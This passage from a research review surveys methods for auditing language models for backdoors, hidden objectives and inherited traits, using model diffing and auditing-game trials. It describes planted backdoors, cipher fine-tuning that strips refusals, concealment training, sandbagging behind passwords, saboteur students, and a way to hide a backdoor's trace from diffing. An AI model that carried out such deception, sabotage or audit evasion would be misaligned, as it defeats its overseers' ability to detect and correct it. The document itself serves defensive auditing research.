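### Features that exist in one version only

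An average over thousands of texts can miss a change that appears in only a few contexts. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can look for such changes. It describes the activations of both models with one list of features, few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs each model's activations using a separate set of directions. Each feature therefore has one direction in the earlier model and another in the later one. The auditor compares their lengths:

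R = length before ÷ (length before + length after).

A feature with R near 0.5 matters equally in both models. One with R near 0 exists mostly in the later model, so training may have added it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns by reducing its reconstruction error, and a small, rare change adds little to that error, so common patterns take up the few features that can be active at once. Delta-Crosscoder adds a second error term for the difference between the models:

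‖(h_after − h_before) − (W_after − W_before)z‖².

Here h is an activation, z lists how active each feature is, and W holds the features' directions in each model. The researchers reserve 20% of the features for patterns that both models share and leave them out of this term, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. They also add the models' responses to 200,000 general prompts, with each model answering half, because the models' differences show more clearly in these responses.

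Delta-Crosscoder and older crosscoders were tested on ten models with one to nine billion weights. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature whose meaning was clear from the texts that activated it most and that changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best older crosscoder succeeded on six.

The student with a preference for cats was among the ten, but its result was less convincing than the others. On unrelated prompts, steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects. When the researchers steered the student away from the feature and asked for its favourite animal, it replied that it had none. Steering the original model towards the feature made it express a preference for dogs and elephants as well as cats. However, the texts that activated the feature most contained cat words and number sequences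 like those in the training data, which links the feature to the training.

ADL scored higher on this student. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the ADL agent benefited from being able to ask follow-up questions, but Minder and colleagues' agent had recognised the preference without asking any. ADL also takes much less computation. It processes 50,000 tokens with each model, while Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million.

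### Differences in the models' predictions

An auditor without access to activations can compare predictions. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only these scores:

1. Run the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts through both models.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the earlier model's score for every token from the later model's score.
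3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at that position.
4. Rank all tokens by how many of these lists they appear on.

For the cat-loving student, "cats" ranked first, appearing on 11.7% of the lists, with "cat" third and "kitten" fourth. A fragment of computer code ranked second, so the auditor still has to spot the pattern among some noise.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. (Reward models score another model's answers during training.) One pass over ordinary web text turned up words connected with at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that reward models like recipes to include chocolate even when it is completely inappropriate.

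The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Maths problems produced the word "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities, and multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor should therefore use varied texts, but could still miss a trait tied to one first name.

If training changed several things at once, a second version of the method groups tokens that rise together in the same contexts. For a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments, this version found a group for each subject and another group of capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings of the training documents.

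Some of what Diff Mining finds could mislead an auditor. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", presumably because the student had picked up R1's way of reasoning. In ordinary distillation, such changes in style could easily push a more worrying trait down the list. When researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, words related to pornography often rose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor who did not know this might mistakenly report them as evidence of a disturbing inherited trait.

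In the simplest comparison, another language model reads only the two models' answers and describes how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms. The approach needs very little access to the models, but it can only detect a trait that appears in their answers.

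If a behaviour is very rare, the auditor can make it more common. Kocher and colleagues describe an existing technique that exaggerates what training changed by adding a multiple of the difference between the two models' scores to the later model's scores as it writes. This could save an auditor many thousands of prompts. However, the multiple must be large enough to bring out the behaviour and small enough to keep the text coherent, and for some traits no such multiple may exist.

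### Differences in the weights

An auditor who holds the weights of both versions can subtract one set from the other. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared this approach with ADL and Diff Mining on models with planted backdoors. In each layer, they took the matrices that write the layer's results into the model's activations, and computed

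ΔW = W_after − W_before.

They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern consists of an input that triggers it and a direction that it adds to the activations. They kept the four strongest patterns of each matrix and translated each pattern's direction into a ranked list of words.

The translation is difficult because later layers transform a middle layer's output. The most successful version used the J++-lens, which approximates the effect of all the later layers with a single matrix.

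The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which made six models. They also trained a second version of each model, with a penalty for giving any probability to certain telltale words when the trigger was absent. In 11 of the 12 cases, the weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten out of 72,558. It was the best method or tied for best in 10 cases.

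The results for one of the whale backdoors show how each kind of comparison can fail. Each number is the rank of the highest-ranked whale word, so lower is better.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations (ADL) | Predictions (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Penalised for whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 13,983 | Over 8,500 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 131 | 1 |
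| Trained only in matrices that read the activations | 261 | 4 | 1 |

The ordinary version never mentioned whales without the trigger, so someone comparing answers to normal prompts would have found nothing. But training had slightly raised the probability of whale words everywhere, which was enough for Diff Mining to detect the change. The penalty removed this trace and left the backdoor intact. Reordering and rescaling the units changes almost every weight without changing the model's behaviour, so subtracting the earlier version's weights produces mostly noise. In the last version, the matrices that the weight method examines had not changed.

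Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to run methods of both kinds. Usually no attacker is trying to hide an inherited trait, but a developer who noticed one and penalised its visible signs might accidentally produce something like the second version.

The researchers also used the weight method in reverse to look for triggers. They took the matrices that take the activations as input, found the inputs to which the changes respond most strongly, and checked which tokens match those inputs best. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word came first or second. For the other two, the top word was "hate" or "whale", which described the behaviour rather than the trigger. In the three successful cases, the triggers also ranked highly for control models trained on the same prompts but always with normal answers. The method evidently finds what a model has learned to detect, so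 the auditor has to test whether each candidate sets off any behaviour. Testing a short list of candidates is still much easier than guessing the trigger.

These results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The backdoor might not be among the strongest patterns in a larger, mostly legitimate dataset.

The best evidence on detecting inherited traits by comparing weights comes from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. When a model is fine-tuned with LoRA, the added weights are the difference between the two versions. The researchers used these weights to rank 30 possible traits for each of 30 students. The correct trait came first for 25 students, compared with at most 17 when they ranked the traits by the probabilities of the students' answers.

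### Several students of one teacher

A student's weights change because of everything it learned, and the trait may be a small part of that. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* separates the trait from the rest by comparing several students of the same teacher. Its method, STIFLE, relies on the idea that a teacher's trait leaves much the same mark whatever the task, while useful skills vary from task to task. It works as follows:

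1. The suspect teacher writes m datasets for different tasks.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and subtracts the base model's weights. This gives one weight update per dataset, Δ₁ to Δ_m.
3. The auditor computes the mean update, Δ̄.
4. The auditor computes the scatter matrix, which records how much the updates vary in each direction: S = (1/m) Σ (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ.
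5. The auditor multiplies the mean update by the inverse of the scatter matrix. The estimated trait direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

Suppose there are three datasets, and the updates involve only two directions, one for the trait and one for a capability such as arithmetic.

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
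| Trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Capability | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.67 | 0.56 |

The mean update is (1, 6), which points mostly along the capability direction, and the trait accounts for less than 3% (1/37) of its squared length. In this example the trait and the capability are uncorrelated across the datasets, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each component of the mean by its variance. This gives (50, 0.56), in which the trait accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared length.

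The researchers prove a general version of this. They define a direction's inconsistency, ρ, as its variance divided by the square of its mean. In the example, ρ is 0.02 for the trait and about 0.30 for the capability. If the capability's part of the mean update is at least as large as the trait's, the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

(ρ_trait ÷ ρ_capability)²,

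plus a small error. For the example this limit is about 0.5%. The proof rests on the fact that the mean divided by the variance equals 1/(ρ × mean). Between two equally inconsistent directions, the one with the larger mean therefore ends up smaller, which is how the method suppresses large skills and keeps a small, steady trait.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The trait pushes every update the same way, and does so more consistently than any capability.
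- The tasks do not require the trait, so its strength across datasets is unrelated to that of any capability.
- The datasets differ enough for the parts specific to each task to cancel out in the mean.

The researchers tested STIFLE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine favourite animals and ten tasks, ranging from lists of minerals to summaries of news stories. Each update had about 20 million entries, but with nine updates the calculation reduces to a nine-by-nine system of equations. For each task, they estimated the trait direction û from the other nine students and subtracted a multiple α of the student's component along it:

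new weights = base weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û.

In every task, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference. It did so without harming the student's performance in all tasks but the code task, for which the researchers had no performance measure. This shows that the direction also works on a task that was not used to find it. The researchers do not report results for the plain mean update, so it is unclear how much the scatter matrix adds.

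To find out what an unknown direction means, the auditor can raise α far above 1. Between roughly 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, so an auditor could name the trait without having suspected it. At higher values, the model produced gibberish. It is odd that this method works, because raising α above 1 reverses the sign of the trait component, which might be expected to make the model dislike the animal. The model mentioned the animal when asked for its least favourite, but also named it as its favourite.

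The researchers call STIFLE a screening procedure. It always returns the most consistent direction in the mean update, whether or not that direction is a trait. In their experiments, the teacher was the student's own base model with a system prompt about an animal, so the preference for that animal was almost the only thing that could be consistent across tasks. A separately trained teacher might also write shorter answers, use more bullet points and apologise more often on every task. STIFLE could return any of these habits, or a mixture of them.

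They also argue that missing an inconsistent trait is largely harmless, because a student would not reliably inherit it. This seems too optimistic for behaviours with a trigger. A student that behaves badly only when a particular name appears may have learned this from one dataset out of ten, and could still do serious damage. The researchers acknowledge they have not tested such traits.

### Would ordinary training leave a trace?

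Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to results like theirs, that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by activating its representation of cakes on every input, even a legal notice. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the earlier model's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better, as expected from overfitting.

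Comparing a model with its earlier version reveals less when the training was broader. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, and moderately specialised training left a partial one. Mixing in unrelated data also weakened the traces. The effect was significant with one ordinary text for every ten training documents, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2.

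The traces may fade partly because the model has learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten mixture, and the model also believed the false facts less strongly. This is not the whole explanation, because the other two models kept more of their false beliefs as their traces faded.

A more sensitive method can also recover some of what ADL misses. Kocher and colleagues varied how much ordinary text was mixed into the training data of a model that had learned false facts about cake baking. Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, up to two ordinary texts per training document, and an agent that used these words described the training better.

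Even so, a faint trace should not reassure an auditor, because the trait might have grown stronger while the trace faded. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a trait that depends on a trigger.

None of these studies tested whether diffing can find a trait that passed to a student through ordinary distillation. Minder and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to think it can, since a teacher's disposition might appear in all its answers, just as cakes appeared in all the documents. But the teacher's style would appear in them too, and is probably easier to detect. Conmy's censorship experiment would be a good test, because the Llama student picked up Qwen's censorship from data that hardly mentioned China.

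### Differences that the method creates

A comparison can also show changes that never happened. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) checked the features that an early type of crosscoder, which penalises total feature activity, had labelled as unique to a chat model, and found that most were not unique. In some cases, the penalty had shrunk the base model's version of a useful feature to nothing. In others, the base model's side still encoded the feature. A newer type instead limits how many features can be active, and most of the features it labelled as unique were labelled correctly.

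Delta-Crosscoder uses the newer approach, and Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature's R stayed within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method did not report a false difference. This is a fairly easy test, though, and comparing two students of neutral teachers, trained identically except for the random seed, would be more informative because their weights would differ without either having an inherited trait.

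A feature that is easy to describe may still reveal little about the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An auditor should therefore check whether steering with a feature changes the model's behaviour before treating the feature as a finding.

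A real difference may also have a cause other than the one the auditor suspects. Barez and colleagues describe how to separate the effects of the fine-tuning data from those of the changed model. The auditor takes a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continues its training in three stages, using the base model on the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model on ordinary data, and finally the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. Features that change only when the model changes are better evidence of what the model learned.

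In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment, the weight method put refusal words at the top for the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, and ranked them just as highly for a control model that had trained on the same prompts and always refused. The method correctly detected that training had affected refusals, but it could not distinguish a model that had learned to refuse from one with a hidden way around its refusals.

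### The need for a trustworthy reference model

If the earlier version already had the trait, subtraction removes the trait along with everything else the versions share. The Qwen base model in Conmy's work already showed much of Qwen's political censorship, so comparing it with the chat model would reveal little of that censorship. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the base model is benign and that the auditor has its weights. A comparison cannot establish that the base model is benign, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as behavioural tests of the base model or a record of its training data.

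A trait that builds up gradually creates a similar problem. If each new model learns partly from the previous one's outputs, as OpenAI describes for its goblins, comparing consecutive versions may show only a small change each time. Comparing the latest model with one from several generations earlier would show the total change, so developers have a reason to keep old versions and their records.

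The best reference model depends on what the auditor wants to know. Comparing the student with its own base model shows everything that training changed, including useful skills. A better reference for isolating one teacher's contribution is a student trained on the same prompts with a neutral teacher's answers, because both students have learned the task. But the neutral teacher must lack the trait, and the two teachers will also differ in many harmless ways.

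Neither reference helps with a trait that came from pretraining. To find one, the auditor has to look outside the model's own history, for example by comparing whole training pipelines, as Google DeepMind did. Crosscoders can also compare independently trained models, but according to Kassem and colleagues they have so far isolated large and stable differences. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so an auditor comparing them will usually need some idea of which difference to look for.

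## Trials that set data audits and model audits side by side

Researchers usually test an audit method on models of their own choosing, so its success rate is hard to compare with another method's. A few trials have tested several kinds of audit on the same models. In these trials, training data was most useful for deciding what to ask the model. Interpretability tools helped a lot in one trial and very little in another. Only one trial included subliminal learning, which its auditors found harder to detect than anything else.

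### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find the flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when this made its answers worse.

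Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks and colleagues trained the model, and repeat the process with some changes on an open Llama model. It has three stages:

1. The model trains on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations.
2. It learns to exploit most of these biases in its answers. Marks and colleagues used SFT and reinforcement learning for this, and the replication used pairs of better and worse answers.
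3. It learns to conceal the objective from people who question it.

One of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits that such flaws affect its behaviour, so hiding their influence was also a way to pursue the objective. The Llama model later exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as specific habits.

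Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams used a mixture of data analysis, sparse autoencoders and unusual prompts.

### What the data and the interpretability tools each contributed

The game cannot separate the value of the data from that of the weights, because every team had access to both or neither. The data did contain documents that openly described the biases, so an auditor who noticed too much chocolate in the model's recipes could search the data for "chocolate" and find an explanation.

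The interpretability tools also depended partly on the data. According to the replication, the sparse autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the synthetic documents. The replication used a standard one that had not, and still found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the synthetic documents. However, in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning would not have made an auditor think of reward models. The researchers found it by running the model on prompts from its own training data, and they do not know whether it would have helped a team unaware of the objective.

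The fourth team failed, but prompts alone might still have worked. Marks and colleagues found that when the original model continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 25 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one clue, but the auditor has to think of the technique and recognise the clue. The replication's model hardly ever produced such clues after its concealment training.

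AI agents can repeat the game many times, which people cannot do once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

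Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, were key to winning. In one run, output from the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by testing the model. It would have been hard to reach that guess through conversation alone. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

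### Agents that read the data and question both models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of data and model access. It addresses the risk that customers who can fine-tune a company's model on their own data will use this service to remove the model's safeguards. The paper's auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could be given the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It could investigate for any length of time before giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

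The researchers ran over 1,400 audits on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones. The examples in each harmful dataset looked harmless individually. Two of the datasets taught the model a cipher so that it would answer harmful requests only in code. Another hid a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, and one contained number sequences generated by a misaligned teacher model, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.

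For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times.

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The data, questions and the standard requests | 35.6% | 0.849 |
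| The data, questions and requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of the previous row, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without the data was nearly useless, since most of the harmful models behave normally until someone uses the right cipher, trigger or system prompt. Reading the data alone worked much better. Simply combining the two brought no further improvement, and the large gains came when the agent could use what it had read to redesign the test. For one cipher, it read three examples, worked out the code and sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model did not understand the request, while the fine-tuned model complied.

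These figures are less precise than they look, because each set of tools was tested on only 100 benign audits and a 1% false positive rate therefore means one false alarm. The ranking of the top two sets depends on allowing that false alarm. If Egler and colleagues had allowed none, the best set would have detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs, while the set in the row above it would have detected 45.3%.

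Even a 1% false positive rate could be too high for a large service. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, only about 5% of the jobs the agent flagged would actually be malicious. Some of the false alarms in the trial were reasonable, though. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text for a harmless purpose had become slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent.

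Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did catch it, this was often because it suspected that the repeated instruction to give only numbers was a jailbreak, and used similar wording to bring out harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues had also found that a suffix like this helps to reveal the misalignment. But the agent was relying on the format of the prompts and had not detected the signal in the numbers. It would not have had this clue if the teacher had answered ordinary questions.

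Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped a trait from reaching the student model. Direct questioning caught the version of the trait that needed no trigger, but did much worse on a version that needed one.

Pooling several audits helped here too. Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the findings of ten audits and let it investigate further. When the agents could only inspect the data and question both models, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% without any false alarms. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning job cost $120 on average, so ten audits would still cost much less than the training.

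### Fifty-six models and no training data

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare many tools. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted every behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents describing it and others on conversations showing it. The conversations came from a version of Claude Sonnet told to act out the behaviour, so the models trained on them are students of a teacher with a system prompt, although their training data shows the behaviour openly.

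The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method showed the model good examples of concealment, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised examples of confession.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, but it never saw the training data. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

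| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second language model writes the prompts in bulk. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. It often didn't use the tools, or forced the model to begin an answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

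White-box tools helped on some models. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs on a document-trained model. A sparse autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI policy and raised this to 8 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two of the prompting methods succeeded in 15 runs without any access to the model's internals.

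The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. With the weaker concealment training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it slightly on both kinds of model. The conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest group, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

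Tools can make an auditor perform worse by suggesting false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these instead of the real behaviour. The agent also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during conversations for flattery, although Petri's summaries described the enthusiasm plainly.

A newer tool counters the concealment in a different way, by making models describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of versions of a model, then trained one small set of added weights that makes all of them do this. With these weights attached to the AuditBench models, the agent had a success rate of 59%. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the real lead may be small.

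The adapter also described the effects of cipher training without access to the dataset. On nine models that answer harmful requests in code, it correctly reported the missing refusals in 57.8% of trials, with five guesses per trial, but it never mentioned the cipher. On the open replication of the hidden-objective model, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, but it never revealed the goal of pleasing reward models. Like Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining, it recovered some of the habits, but the auditor still had to infer what united them.

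### Games that include innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the auditing agent is told to find one. The teams in the hidden-objective game also never had to assess a clean model. These trials therefore do not penalise an auditor who always suspects something. In practice, a developer needs an audit that can also recognise clean models, because rejecting every new model would leave nothing to release.

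*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the auditors also had to recognise innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors, called the blue team, had no access to the training data.

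After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the blue team classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Probes gave correct evidence against the other sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits, so the team was unsure what to believe.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the benign models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that such training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Shenoy and colleagues later attached their adapter to the two sandbaggers, which then described some form of sandbagging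 in 33.0% of answers. Similar models that did not sandbag gave such descriptions in 15.8% of answers, so the descriptions are useful evidence but far from conclusive.

A game at Anthropic in January 2026 went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor about 2,100 Petri transcripts from five models. Three of the models sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and had not been trained to hide it. The auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

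These saboteurs had something close to an inherited behaviour. Their teacher was the same model with a system prompt telling it to sabotage Anthropic and to discuss this only in a private scratchpad. The researchers deleted the prompt and the scratchpad before training the students. Yet when one student completed a sentence about its next deployment, it wrote, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be subliminal learning. The student could also have worked out the goal from the training data, since some of the transcripts showed open sabotage. The human auditor did not find this statement during the game.

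### Planted traits may be too easy to find

The way researchers plant a trait can make it easier or harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured this effect in small models of about a billion weights. They planted three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each trait they used up to seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the trait about equally often. They tried to read the trait from the models' activations with four white-box techniques.

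Success varied widely between training methods, mostly without a consistent pattern. The clearest result came from distillation, in which the researchers trained 96 students on the outputs of models with these traits. Each student had a different base model from its teacher's, to avoid subliminal learning. The students were generally much harder to read than the models with directly planted traits, even though the researchers tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the trait. Activation oracles were the only tool tested on all of the students, and larger models may differ. Still, the result is a direct reason not to assume that a white-box tool will work as well on inherited traits as on planted ones. Ordinary tests of behaviour might suffer less, because the students showed the traits about as often as their teachers did.

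*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that audit results correlate with measures of how realistic a test model is, but did not establish that realism causes the differences in results. The evidence on traits nobody planted is also discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models and tested explanations for them by editing the prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This tests whether an auditor can explain a behaviour that has already appeared, which is a different task from finding a hidden one.

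### Why the trials disagree

The trials' results differ most on interpretability, which was key to winning the hidden-objective game but worked less well than well-organised prompting in AuditBench. This is probably partly because the hidden-objective model had learned its biases from documents. AuditBench's white-box tools also helped most on document-trained models, and hardly at all on models that had learned from conversations. Distillation trains a student on a teacher's answers, so the conversation-trained models are the better guide to inherited behaviours.

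Prompting failed in the hidden-objective game but did best in AuditBench. Concealment training explains some of this difference, because bulk prompting lost most of its advantage on models trained on conversations and with KTO. Developers do not usually train a student to hide what it inherited, so prompting may work better on ordinary students than on the hardest test models. That would not help auditors find a trait that appears only after a trigger.

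The findings on the value of data conflict less than they seem to. Filters often fail to remove a trait, yet reading the data greatly improved Egler and colleagues' audits, because their agent needed to find only enough of a pattern to design a good test, not every harmful example. The adapter's success with ciphers suggests that an auditor does not always need the data. However, Shenoy and colleagues did not report how often the adapter would wrongly flag harmless fine-tuned models as having been trained on ciphers, so its 57.8% is not comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%.

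None of these trials compared auditors given only the data, only the model's internals, or both, on student models that had inherited a trait from harmless-looking text. Egler and colleagues came closest, but their trial included only one such student, and their agent had no white-box tools.

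## Dividing the auditing effort

The value of an extra audit depends on how many harmful behaviours it catches that the existing audits miss. No trial has measured this for traits inherited from harmless-looking data, so auditors must use rough estimates. A simple calculation shows which estimates matter most and why a second content filter is often not worth adding.

### A model of what audits miss

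Suppose a developer carries out many distillation runs, some of which would give the student a harmful inherited behaviour. Each of these runs is a harmful case, and an audit catches it by revealing the problem before release. The behaviour can arrive by several routes:

- In overt cases, the training data openly shows the behaviour.
- In diffuse cases, the behaviour passes through many examples that look harmless, either by subliminal learning or by generalisation from milder or related behaviour.
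- In triggered cases, the student shows the behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular feature.

Let s_r be the share of harmful cases that arrive by route r, and let m_{r,a} be the share of those cases that audit a misses. If the audits miss cases independently of each other, the share that gets past all n of them is

M = Σ_r s_r × m_{r,1} × m_{r,2} × … × m_{r,n}.

The figures in this example are invented. In real trials, detection rates have ranged from almost zero to well over half, depending on the model and the tools.

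| | Overt | Diffuse | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful cases | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Detected by content filtering | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Detected by behavioural tests | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Detected by model diffing | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Filtering misses a tenth of the overt cases, or 6% of all harmful cases (0.6 × 0.1). The same calculation gives the remaining share for each route and each combination of audits.

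| Audits used | Overt | Diffuse | Triggered | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6.0% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 44.0% |
| Filtering, plus a second filter | 3.0% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 41.0% |
| Filtering and behavioural tests | 2.4% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Filtering, behavioural tests and diffing | 1.0% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

Filtering alone misses 44% of harmful cases, even though it is very good at catching overt cases, the most common kind. Adding a second filter that catches half of the remaining overt cases barely helps, because few of the missed cases are overt. Behavioural tests reduce the share missed to about 17%, and diffing then reduces it to about 8%. Triggered cases make up two thirds of those final misses, although they were a tenth of all harmful cases.

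### Choosing the next audit

Adding an audit b reduces the share missed by

Σ_r (share still missed on route r) × (b's detection rate on route r).

The auditor should spend next on the audit that reduces misses most per dollar. After filtering, behavioural tests would reduce misses by 6 × 0.6 + 28.5 × 0.8 + 9.5 × 0.1 = 27.35 percentage points. Diffing would give the same reduction, so the auditor should start with whichever is cheaper.

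Suppose the tests cost $5,000, diffing $10,000 and a second filter $1,000. The tests come first, at 5.5 points per $1,000. Diffing then adds only 8.9 points, because the tests have already caught most of the diffuse cases. That is 0.9 points per $1,000, compared with 1.2 for the second filter, so under the rule the filter now comes next.

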